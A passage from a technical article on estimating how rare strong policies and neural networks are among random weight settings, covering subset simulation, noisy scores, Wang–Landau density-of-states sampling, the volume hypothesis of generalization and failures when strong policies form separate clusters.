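where w is the current set of weights, ξ is a fresh draw from the reference distribution, and a is a step size between 0 and 1. The shrunken weights have variance 1 − a² and the noise has variance a². These add up to 1, so the new weights follow the reference distribution again. *MCMC Methods for Functions* (2012) derives this move under the name preconditioned Crank–Nicolson proposal. As *Ensemble sampler for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2020) points out, a chain that samples the Gaussian reference distribution alone always accepts it. In splitting, only the level can cause a rejection.

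The same move works for any policy that a program can compute from Gaussian numbers. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) compute discrete variables this way in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*. For example, the sign of a Gaussian number can represent the result of a fair coin toss, and small moves change that sign only occasionally.

### Step size and the cost of an evaluation

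Small steps produce near-copies of the current policy, and large steps usually ruin a good one. Among policies with at least 90 of the 100 decisions right, flipping one random decision keeps the total at 90 or more only about 20% of the time, because most of these policies have exactly 90 right and another mistake puts them below that. Flipping two succeeds equally often, since it can correct one decision and spoil another. Flipping ten succeeds about once in 1,500 attempts. Zuev recommends adjusting the step size at each level until the chain accepts 30% to 50% of its proposals.

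Sampling neural networks can require very small steps. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a step size of a = 0.002 to sample networks according to how well they fit data. The chain accepted about 48% of proposals with 5 layers and 27% with 10. Even if it accepted every proposal, a weight's correlation with its starting value would take about 350,000 moves to fall to one half. A network's behaviour may change sooner than its individual weights do. Pezzetti and Favaro (2024), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, prove that after a change of variables the acceptance rate approaches 1 as networks get wider, whatever the step size. Their theorem covers fitting data, and the acceptance rate may behave differently under a hard score threshold.

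Every proposed move requires an evaluation, even if the move is rejected. Oller and colleagues took about 200 seconds to run 10,000 small networks for 20 episodes each on CartPole, using a 32-core machine. The same number of networks took about four hours on Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip up. Splitting with 1,000 particles, keeping a tenth at each level, draws about 15,400 policies to reach a log-rarity of 55.9 bits. If each replacement takes ten moves, the total is 145,000 evaluations, which would take about 50 minutes at CartPole's speed and two and a half days at Acrobot's.

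### How luck lowers the estimate

A program can average a policy's return over only a limited number of episodes, so luck affects the score. In the experiments of Oller and colleagues, scores varied most from episode to episode for middling policies, which succeeded from some starting positions and failed from others. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, ran 10,000 random networks for 500 episodes each on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. On the one-joint arms, no network's average return came near the maximum, but the returns of some single episodes did, probably because the arm happened to start close to its target.

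Splitting selects for this kind of luck. Suppose strong policies have probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and always pass the test, while a weak policy passes with probability 2⁻²⁰. A random policy then passes with probability

2⁻⁴⁰ + (1 − 2⁻⁴⁰) × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 2⁻²⁰,

so the run reports about 20 bits when the true log-rarity is 40. Only about one in a million of the policies that pass is strong. Using more particles makes the estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 40.

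Moderate noise can also make strong policies seem much less rare than they are. In the example of 100 decisions, suppose each episode's score is the number of correct decisions plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. With one episode per policy, a score of at least 90 has a log-rarity of 27.2 bits, compared with 55.9 bits without noise, and a typical policy that passes makes only about 70 correct decisions. Averaging 20 episodes per policy raises the log-rarity to 53.4 bits, but only 9% of the policies that pass make 90 or more correct decisions.

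Gröger and colleagues selected perturbed language models that did well on a small set of test questions. Luck on those questions may also explain why most of the models lost their advantage on fresh examples.

### More episodes, fixed seeds or sampled noise

Averaging more episodes brings the estimate closer to the log-rarity of a high expected return. The number needed depends on the gap between weak and strong policies. Suppose the weak policies' expected return is one standard deviation of a single episode below the threshold, and that the averages follow a bell curve. With 23 episodes, a weak policy passes with probability of about 2⁻²⁰, as in the example above. With 50 episodes, the probability is about 2⁻⁴⁰, so half of the policies that pass are strong and the estimate is 39 bits. With 64 episodes, the error almost disappears. The usual 5% error rate of a statistical test would be far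 too high here, because weak policies outnumber strong ones by a trillion to one.

Noise also puts policies in the wrong order, which matters when the program sets its levels by sorting. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, bound the probability of ranking two policies wrongly from N episodes each. For normally distributed returns with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their bound becomes

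exp[ −N(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ + σ₂)²) ].

If the standard deviations are equal and the means are one standard deviation apart, 20 episodes give a bound of 8%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same bound.

The program can vary the number of episodes it runs per policy, since an accurate average matters only near the threshold, as *MLMC techniques for discontinuous functions* (2023) notes. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) calculates that choosing the number adaptively makes the total computation proportional to 1/ε^2.5 for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε³ for a fixed number. *Adaptive multilevel subset simulation with selective refinement* (2022) applies the idea within subset simulation, computing a score more precisely only while it is too close to the level to classify. When strong policies are very rare, the program should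 also retest policies that score well above the threshold, since nearly all of them may have been lucky.

Fixing the random seeds removes the noise. If the program tests every policy on the same 20 starting positions, for example, the score is an exact function of the policy. The estimate then describes how rare it is to do well in those 20 episodes, which a policy may manage without doing well in others. The size of the error depends on whether the same seeds are easy for all policies. If one set of seeds in 2²⁰ is so easy that every policy passes, almost any choice of seeds gives the correct 40 bits. If each set instead lets a different fraction 2⁻²⁰ of the weak policies pass, every choice gives 20 bits, and repeating the run with new seeds does not reveal the error.

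*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores each policy by its worst result over several seeds, so one lucky start can't raise the score. This also saves time, because the search can abandon a policy as soon as one run falls below the best minimum found so far. A log-rarity based on this score measures how rare policies that do well in every test episode are. For the same seeds and threshold, it is never lower than the log-rarity based on the average.

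Another approach treats the noise as part of the sampled state. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (Prangle, Everitt and Kypraios, 2016) does this for statistical models by sampling the simulator's random numbers as extra coordinates. For policies, each particle would consist of a policy and the random numbers that determine its episodes, and a move could change either. The score is again an exact function of the particle, so the splitting argument still applies. The run estimates the probability that a random policy passes a random test, which is 2⁻²⁰ in the example. This is also the average of the fixed-seed probabilities over all seeds.

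The particle must keep its recorded score until the chain accepts a new proposal. If the program reran the current policy at every step and used the new result in the comparison, it would no longer sample the intended distribution. To get closer to the truly strong policies, further levels can require a pass in a second batch of episodes, then a third.

*Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) also discusses smoothing the scores by fitting a regression to noisy results and using its predictions instead. The log-rarity then refers to the predicted scores, and the regression may be least accurate among strong policies because its training data contain so few of them.

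### Climbing without a reward

Splitting by score needs particles with different scores. If all 1,000 particles score zero, the best tenth also scores zero and the level can't rise. Breaking the ties at random doesn't help, because the survivors are no closer to a reward than the discarded policies. Chan and colleagues' version of subset simulation draws more samples at such a level until enough of them lie above it. This works for moderate jumps, but if only one policy in a trillion earns any reward, the method amounts to random sampling.

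MountainCar has a plateau of this kind. An underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses a point per step until it reaches the top or 200 steps have passed. For every architecture that Oller and colleagues tested with bias connections, which give each neuron a constant extra input, at least 99.9% of the networks scored the minimum of −200.

Measuring progress by something other than the score can get around a plateau. The product of survival rates is correct for any series of nested sets that ends with exactly the strong policies, however those sets are defined. In MountainCar, one could let episodes run longer and use the policies that reach the top within 2,000 steps, then within 1,000, and so on down to the real requirement. For a robot arm, the sets could depend on how close the arm gets to its target.

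The original score must still define the last set. If a more generous reward replaces that score, the run estimates the log-rarity for a different task. The earlier sets must also contain every strong policy. If some strong policies make no progress by the chosen measure, the run leaves them out and overstates the rarity. To prevent this, each earlier set can include every policy that has made enough progress or is already strong, although the sampler may still have trouble finding the strong policies that make no progress by that measure.

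A poor progress measure leaves the product correct but can make it impossible to estimate. Suppose the 100 decisions earn a reward of 1 if at least 90 are correct and 0 otherwise. Counting all the correct decisions gives the same levels as before. Counting correct decisions only among the first 50 is also valid, because every strong policy gets at least 40 of those right. But reaching 40 accounts for only 16.4 bits, so the last stage has to cover the remaining 39.5 bits in one step. A run with 1,000 particles would almost always return an estimate of zero.

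A measure can also lead the particles in the wrong direction. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives an example in which the score at first rises fastest away from the region that contains most of the failure probability. Over 100 runs, the estimates formed two groups. Runs that missed the main region severely underestimated the failure probability, and so overestimated the log-rarity in bits, while runs that found the region tended to overestimate the probability.

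Dean and Dupuis give a condition for avoiding exponential growth in the number of particles in classic splitting. Roughly, the progress measure must never overstate the rarity between two points. Fixing the number of particles prevents this growth, but a bad measure still wastes particles on policies that don't lead to strong ones.

Distance to a goal is a natural first choice of score. Furuta and colleagues compared 16 reward functions on two goal-reaching tasks and found that a standard learning algorithm was much less sensitive to the exact settings when the reward was a simple distance than when it was sparse. This is only indirect evidence about splitting, because splitting uses small random moves instead of a learning algorithm.

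### How random policies score on standard tasks

Researchers have long used random guessing to check whether a benchmark is too easy. In 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio showed that it solved several popular tasks for networks that process sequences. On control tasks, Oller and colleagues found that switching from Gaussian to uniform weights hardly changed the results, but changing the architecture sometimes had a large effect. In the continuous version of MountainCar, the best of 10,000 networks with two hidden layers averaged 96.1 points, above the 90 needed to solve the task. At most about ten of them reached 90, so the log-rarity is roughly 10 to 13 bits. The best network with no hidden layers scored zero, and adding bias connections to the two-layer networks lowered their best score to 74.2.

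Furuta and colleagues extended the experiment to 12 tasks, including simulated walking robots, with 56,000 random networks and 1,000 episodes per network. They wanted to separate the effect of the policy from luck. Their policy information capacity is the mutual information between the weights Θ and the return R of an episode,

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − average of H(R | Θ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. It is high when different policies get different returns and each policy's own returns are consistent. A variant replaces the return with a yes/no variable for whether an episode was optimal, which is more likely to be yes when the return is high.

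This variant had a correlation of 0.81 with how well a range of learning algorithms did on the tasks, compared with 0.37 for the plain variance of returns. But neither version can substitute for log-rarity. If only strong policies counted as optimal and their probability were 2⁻⁴⁰, the variant could not exceed 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, and a sample of 56,000 policies would almost certainly contain no strong one.

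Nkhumise and colleagues tested both measures on robot arms whose relative difficulty they knew. The original measure rated a two-joint arm as easier than a one-joint arm when rewards were frequent, and the variant rated the two-joint task as easier with sparse rewards than with frequent ones. Training a standard algorithm showed the opposite in both cases. They suspect the cause is random guessing, which samples mostly poor policies when good ones are rare.

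Splitting could reach those good policies, but an exact log-rarity might still be a poor guide to how hard a task is to learn. Across Furuta and colleagues' 12 tasks, the normalized average scores of random policies and of the learning algorithms had a correlation of only 0.14.

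## Estimating volume at every score level in neural networks

Every log-rarity refers to one threshold, and the choice of threshold is often arbitrary. The density of states g(x), which is the volume of policies at each score x, gives the log-rarity at all thresholds at once:

log-rarity(s) = −log₂ Σ g(x), summed over all scores x ≥ s.

For the 100 yes/no decisions, g(x) is the number of ways to choose x correct decisions out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. The same curve gives the normalizing constant at every inverse temperature, because Z(β) is the sum of g(x) × exp(βx) over all scores. It also shows which scores cannot be achieved. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) computed such a curve for small networks learning XOR, the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is on". A network with a single hidden neuron has no volume at zero loss, so no training method can make it solve the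 task.

Splitting, including nested sampling, also gives a log-rarity for each level it passes, but its levels only rise. Density-of-states methods walk up and down over the whole range of scores. They come from statistical physics, where energy takes the place of the score, and they can also track two scores at once. If those are accuracy on training images and accuracy on new images, the resulting curve shows how well a typical network that fits the training images does on new ones.

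### The Wang–Landau algorithm

If g were known, a Markov chain could visit each policy with a probability proportional to 1/g(x) and so spend equal time at every score. Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (2001), showed how to learn g during the walk itself. For a uniform reference distribution, the method works like this:

1. Set the estimate of ln g to 0 for every score, set the increment F to 1, and start a histogram of visits at zero.
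2. Propose a small random change to the current policy, such as flipping a few weights.
3. If the current score is x and the new one is x′, accept the change with probability min(1, g(x)/g(x′)), using the current estimates.
4. Add F to ln g at the score where the walk now stands, and add one visit to the histogram there. Do this after a rejection too.
5. When the histogram is roughly flat, halve F, clear the histogram and continue with the same estimates. A common test for flatness is that the least visited score has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
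6. Stop when F is very small.

At first all the estimates are equal, so the walk accepts every move and drifts to the most common scores. Each visit to a score raises its estimate and makes the next visit less likely, which pushes the walk towards scores it has rarely visited. For the 100 decisions, ln g is 66.8 higher at a score of 50 than at 100. With F at 1, the walk must therefore make about 67 more visits to 50 than to 100 before the estimates are right.

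Once the volume estimates are right, the walk moves from a policy with 90 correct decisions to one with 91 with probability 0.10, and to one with 89 with probability 0.11. Without the correction for volume, it would move down with probability 0.90. The walk spends about 11% of its time on strong policies, which account for 11 of the 101 possible scores, and takes about 12,000 steps on average to get from 50 correct decisions to 90.

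The acceptance rule uses only ratios of g, so the walk determines g only up to a constant factor. The total volume must be 1, which fixes the constant if the walk covers every score. A walk that covers only part of the range gives only relative volumes and leaves the log-rarity unknown.

The estimates change at every step, so the walk is not an ordinary Markov chain, and it lacks the unbiasedness of annealed importance sampling. In *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, Wang and Landau state that the accuracy at each flat histogram is proportional to the increment F, which would make a small enough F sufficient. However, *Kinetic Flat-Histogram Simulations of Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Processes* (2025) lists error saturation, where running longer eventually stops reducing the error, as a common issue. Repeated halving can shrink F so fast that later steps are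 too small to correct earlier mistakes. In *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* (2007), Belardinelli and Pereyra instead reduce F in proportion to 1/t late in the run, where t is the time since the start.

### Overlapping windows

A single random walk can take a long time to cross a wide range of scores. The time grows roughly as the square of the number of levels, so a walk confined to a quarter of the range may need about a sixteenth of the time. Replica-exchange Wang–Landau sampling splits the range into overlapping windows and runs at least one walker in each. Each walker keeps its own estimate of g and rejects any move that would take it out of its window.

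Narrow windows can trap a walker in one part of policy space if the only route to the rest passes through scores outside the window. To prevent this, walkers in neighbouring windows occasionally try to swap policies. *Replica-exchange Wang-Landau sampling* (2014) gives the rule. If walker i holds policy A and walker j holds policy B, they swap with probability

min[1, g_i(A) g_j(B) / (g_i(B) g_j(A))],

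where g_i(A) is walker i's estimate at the score of A. If both estimates are correct up to a constant, the fraction equals 1 and the swap always goes ahead. Both policies must lie in the overlap, however. With windows of 50–80 and 70–100, policies scoring 78 and 72 can change places, but policies scoring 78 and 85 cannot. Through repeated swaps, a policy can travel the whole range, as *Exploring new frontiers in statistical physics with a new, parallel Wang-Landau framework* (2013) points out.

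At the end, the program joins the pieces of ln g, either by shifting each piece up or down until the overlaps agree or by joining neighbouring pieces where their slopes match best. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable replica-exchange framework for Wang-Landau sampling*, note that more windows use more processors but lengthen the round trip across the range, and that very narrow windows increase systematic errors.

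### How the data shape the curve

*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) applies the algorithm to small classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1. The score is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. The runs covered the full range of scores, so the constant could be fixed by making the counts add up to 2^N, the number of possible settings of N weights. The simplest network, a perceptron, classifies an input by the sign of the weighted sum of its components. With 100 weights, it has as many settings as there are policies in the running example.

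The shape of the curve depended strongly on the data. For random inputs labelled by another perceptron, it was a bell curve centred on 50% correct. For images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset, it fell off almost in a straight line on each side of the centre. Both curves were symmetric, because reversing the sign of every weight in a perceptron reverses every answer.

Mele and colleagues tested which features of the data mattered by generating two clouds of points, one per class, and moving them apart. When the clouds overlapped, nearly all weight settings classified about half the points correctly. When the clouds were far apart and on opposite sides of the origin, the curve had peaks at 0% and 100%, and most weight settings classified either every point correctly or every point wrongly. By symmetry, between a quarter and a half of all settings are then perfect, which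 is a log-rarity of one to two bits. Mislabelling some points moved the peaks back towards the centre.

Unequal class sizes also moved the peaks, but only when the angle between the two classes' average points was less than 90 degrees, as it generally is for MNIST digits. The log-rarity of a given accuracy therefore depends on the geometry of the data as well as the number of weights and examples. These curves cover only training accuracy, so they do not show how well the networks would do on new images.

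### The volume hypothesis

Large networks usually have many more weights than training examples, and some of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly do badly on new data. Training still tends to find settings that generalize, meaning they also do well on new data. The usual explanation is that the optimizer is biased toward them. The optimizer is typically stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

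The volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, offers a different explanation. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that do not, so almost any method of finding a fit would find a good one. The claim is about total volume. As Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note, each separate region of good settings may be small if there are enough of them. (The volume around a single trained network is therefore a different quantity.)

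The direct test is guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data, then tests that network on new data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes a theoretical reason to expect this network to do well. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the correct function. Guess and check takes at most 1/p draws on average, because the correct function always fits. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. So if the correct function has a log-rarity of 30 bits (p = 2⁻³⁰), the chance that guess and check with 250 examples returns a network with an error above 10% is less than 0.4%. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the log-rarity of the correct function, however many weights the network has.

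Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved in October that volume can produce generalization in deep networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the correct function. A larger one of width W and depth D can contain the small one in many ways, with the surplus weights free to vary, and these versions take up a lot of volume. For a network drawn uniformly from those that fit n examples, the chance of an error on a new input is then at most of the order of

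w × d × W × D / n,

up to logarithmic factors. The bound requires a lot of data. For a small network of width 10 and depth 2 inside one of width 100 and depth 4, the product is 8,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing until there are many thousands of examples. It still gives a useful bound when a limited number of training labels are wrong, even though the network has to fit those too.

### Guess and check against gradient descent

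Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalized about as well as SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of that result to the starting weights. They used each method to fit 2,000 small image networks to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed.

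Large weights make the outputs so extreme that the loss is tiny as soon as the network fits the data, and SGD practically stops there. Rescaling a layer does not change the classes this kind of network predicts, so the scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted the data perfectly, yet SGD improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. Good networks must therefore have occupied only a small share of the fitting volume in these experiments.

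Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess and check about the same. Making them deeper made guess and check worse and SGD either worse or no better. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved a different pattern for matrix factorization, a simplified model in which a product of weight matrices must reconstruct a simple matrix from a few measurements. As width increases, guess and check eventually does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. As depth increases, it approaches perfect generalization, although that proof covers only linear networks with normalized Gaussian weights. Earlier work showed that gradient descent generalizes well in such models, so the volume hypothesis is false for at least some wide networks.

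Guess and check cannot go far beyond these small training sets. If a network's answers were uniformly random, fitting n images from two classes would have a log-rarity of n bits, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images. Fitting 600 images from ten classes would have a log-rarity of about 1,990 bits.

### Evidence from density estimates

Wang–Landau sampling can reach much rarer fits, and its early results favoured the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used networks that learn from 40 points to tell two interlocking spirals apart. At the training loss that ordinary training reached, accuracy on new points averaged 83–87% over the whole volume, compared with 71–78% for the trained networks.

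Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to house prices, MNIST digits and the electronic properties of polymers. Entropy here is the logarithm of volume. For the larger networks, they replaced single-weight changes with simulated molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving atoms and uses the gradient of the loss to move them all at once. On MNIST, with 250 training images, a network of 362 weights and a training loss of 0.04, the accuracy with the most volume was about 76%, while SGD reached 68%. As a check, they ran an ordinary low-temperature simulation, in which accuracy slowly climbed towards 76%.

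The advantage was small for the polymers and shrank as networks got wider. In a spiral task with 250 training points, it was gone at a width of 1,000 (about a million weights). The volumes also depend on the reference distribution, which is uniform over a limited range for each weight, though Yang and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the range did not alter the results qualitatively.

Some of the same researchers then studied grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reported an even larger advantage for high-volume networks in this setting. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested robustness on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). After memorizing new, noisy data, networks sampled by volume still solved about 95% of the original test problems, compared with about 75% for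 networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer.

### Does the size of the training set settle the dispute?

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two sets of results disagreed because Peleg and Hein had used so few images. They estimated the joint density of training and test accuracy for three networks with weights of +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. Each learned to sort images into ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 examples from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

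The runs used replica exchange with four or six walkers, each on its own graphics processor. A typical move flipped between three and nine weights, and about 40% of moves were accepted. With 300 or 600 images, each walker took between 412 million and 969 million steps, and the longest run lasted 27 days.

The table compares the test accuracy of the two approaches, in per cent. The number before each slash is the accuracy with the most volume among networks that fit every training image, and the number after it is the average for gradient descent on the full training set.

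| Training set | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5 / 58.7 | 29.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6 / 83.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 68.7 / 84.1 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7 / 58.8 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 61.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1 / 76.5 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 62.0 / 77.5 |
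| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

Volume falls off steeply on both sides of its peak, so guess and check would almost always give a score near the peak. The peak also gets sharper with more data. Gradient descent does better in all 18 comparisons, but its average lead shrinks from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 14 with 300 and 11 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

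The gap clearly shrinks between 30 and 300 images, but the trend is much weaker after that. Against SGD with small batches, the gap grew slightly from 300 to 600 images in three of the six cases. Part of the shrinkage may also come from the scale, since two accuracies that both approach 100% must converge. If we compare error rates instead, the base network with the most common accuracy makes 1.7 times as many mistakes on MNIST as the trained one when there are 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

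Data size alone also can't explain why the two sets of results differ. Pakman and colleagues place Yang and colleagues' experiments in the large-data regime, but volume beat SGD in an MNIST run with only 250 images. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent ahead by 8 to 17 points. The number of examples per weight may matter more. This ratio was about 0.7 in Yang and colleagues' MNIST run and at most 0.008 in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, and the advantage of volume in the spiral task faded as the ratio fell. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in the type of weights, the training method and whether they compare networks at equal loss or at a perfect fit.

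### From relative volumes to the rarity of agents

To keep the computation manageable, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracy within a 10-point window around the peak. Their curves therefore give relative volumes inside that window, not the fraction of all networks that fit the data or generalize well. The curves also do not show how rare the trained networks are among those that fit the data. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the window ran from 62.0% to 71.9%, while networks trained by gradient descent averaged 83.2%. Estimating absolute log-rarity would require a chain of windows reaching down to ordinary random networks, which get about 10% of the images right.

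All these networks are classifiers, whose accuracy on a fixed set of images can be computed exactly and quickly. Estimates of an agent's expected return are noisy, and at the speeds Oller and colleagues reported for small networks, 412 million evaluations would take 95 days on CartPole and 19 years on Acrobot. Sparse rewards are as much of an obstacle for this method as for splitting, because the acceptance rule accepts every move when all scores are equal.

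## Strong policies in separate clusters

Splitting and annealing find strong policies by improving on weaker ones, so they reach only the kinds of strong policy that are similar to weaker policies they have already sampled. This is a problem when strong policies form separate clusters, because small changes can't lead from one cluster to another without passing through weaker policies. If a run loses a cluster before reaching the strong policies in it, its estimate omits that cluster's volume. The estimated log-rarity can then be several bits too high, and nothing in the output indicates the error.

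A typical run is accurate if every cluster with much of the volume at the top has about the right proportion of the particles at each earlier level. It is also accurate if the Markov chain moves between clusters often enough to restore the proportions after each level. The error formulas for splitting assume that the chain does this.

### A robot that slides or walks

Suppose the score of a simulated robot is the distance it travels. Some policies slide along the floor and others walk. One random policy in 1,024 covers the first metre, and only one in 2,000 of these policies walks. Sliders rarely get much further, but a clumsy walk is fairly easy to improve. Of the policies that cover the first metre, one walker in 1,024 reaches the final threshold, compared with one slider in 200 million. Walkers therefore make up 99% of the strong policies. The log-rarity is 31.0 bits, and it would be 37.6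 bits if only sliders existed.

With 500 particles at the one-metre level, the chance that none of them walks is (1999/2000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. If small changes cannot turn a slider into a walker, a run without walkers continues with sliders alone and ends near 37.6 bits, 6.6 bits too many. The other 22% of runs usually contain one walker in 500, which is four times the true proportion, so they overestimate the probability about fourfold and give a log-rarity of about 29 bits.

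The average estimate is still correct. As multiples of the true probability, the runs without walkers give 0.01 and the others average about 4.5, and 0.78 × 0.01 + 0.22 × 4.5 is very close to 1. But no single run comes within one bit (a factor of two) of the true probability. This calculation also makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that a run with one walker keeps it. If the next level comes before walking gives an advantage, the run may well discard its only walker.

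The user would need about 6,000 particles to cut the chance of missing the walkers to 5%, and about 200,000 to estimate their proportion to within 10%. Both numbers depend on the cluster's smallest share at any level, which they do not know in advance. Annealing has the same weakness, since a cluster can have a tiny share of the tilted distribution at a low inverse temperature and nearly all of it at a high one.

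*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes this pattern in classic splitting, where particles can reach their target through an upper or a lower channel. When the score was the distance from the starting point, about half the runs used each channel and the two halves gave similar estimates. When the score was the horizontal position, very few runs went through the upper channel, but their estimates were much larger than those of the other runs. The method is unbiased with either score, but with the second, a few runs accounted for much of the average, and the confidence intervals were very wide.

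### Breitung's counterexamples

Engineers have studied this failure in subset simulation. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed several small problems that lead the method astray. The simplest has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the signs reversed so that higher scores are rarer, the score is the larger of two functions:

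- a(x₁) = 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 after that
- b(x₂) = x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 after that

The rare event is a score of at least 0, which requires x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5. The first condition is about 110 times as likely as the second, so it accounts for 99% of the volume at the top. At the levels in between, however, its share is very different:

| Score threshold | Points that reach it | Log-rarity in bits | Share that qualify through x₁ |
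|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | x₁ ≥ 1.5 or x₂ ≥ 1.6 | 3.1 | 57% |
| −0.5 | x₁ ≥ 3.5 or x₂ ≥ 1.8 | 4.8 | 0.6% |
| −0.3 | x₁ ≥ 3.7 or x₂ ≥ 2 | 5.5 | 0.5% |
| −0.2 | x₁ ≥ 3.8 or x₂ ≥ 3 | 9.5 | 5% |
| −0.1 | x₁ ≥ 3.9 or x₂ ≥ 4 | 13.6 | 60% |
| 0 | x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5 | 14.9 | 99% |

A run that keeps the best tenth of 500 particles has 50 survivors at its second level. An average of only about 0.5 of them qualify through x₁, so most runs move toward x₂ = 5 and end with an estimate near 21.7 bits instead of 14.9.

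The 100 runs mentioned earlier, whose estimates formed two groups, used this problem. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports that 77 of them missed the main region. The average estimate over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the true 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, about three times the true value.

More particles would eventually solve this problem, but they may not help much with another of Breitung's examples, in which a valley of low scores separates the main region from nearly all random points. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) picture each particle climbing straight uphill from its starting point. Some starting points lead to the main region in the piecewise linear problem, but hardly any do in the valley problem, so even a large first sample may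 not contain one.

Breitung also argued that the same rare event can be easy or hard to estimate depending on the score that leads up to it. One pair of scores shares the rare event x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4. With a linear score for each condition, subset simulation gave the correct probability of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. After an S-shaped function replaced the x₂ part, the particles moved towards x₁ = 5 and the estimate fell to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which adds 6.8 bits. (The S-shaped formula as printed should in fact lead the particles the right way, so it may contain an error.)

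In the piecewise linear problem, scoring points by the larger of x₁ − 4 and x₂ − 5 instead changes only the ranking of the weaker points. The rare event and its log-rarity stay the same, but points that qualify through x₁ now make up more than half the volume at every level, so a run is very unlikely to lose them.

Breitung's main complaint is that users cannot tell when this has gone wrong. A run that has lost its walkers still has ordinary survival rates at every level, so the usual formula estimates a small error. Breitung recommended using subset simulation only where another method can verify the result.

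### A separate threshold for each region

One response is to stop the clusters from competing with each other. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, divide the space into regions of known volume, each consisting of a range of directions from the origin. Every region has its own threshold, which rises so that a fixed share of the particles there survives, whatever their scores are elsewhere. The Markov chain can still cross from one region to another. When a region reaches the final threshold, the program stops sampling it and records its contribution. The estimate is

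P(strong) ≈ Σ P(region j) × ρ^(T_j) × f_j,

where the sum runs over the regions, ρ is the share that survives each level, T_j is the number of intermediate levels that region j needed, and f_j is the fraction of its last particles that reach the final threshold. The run ends once the unfinished regions could add at most 0.1% to the total.

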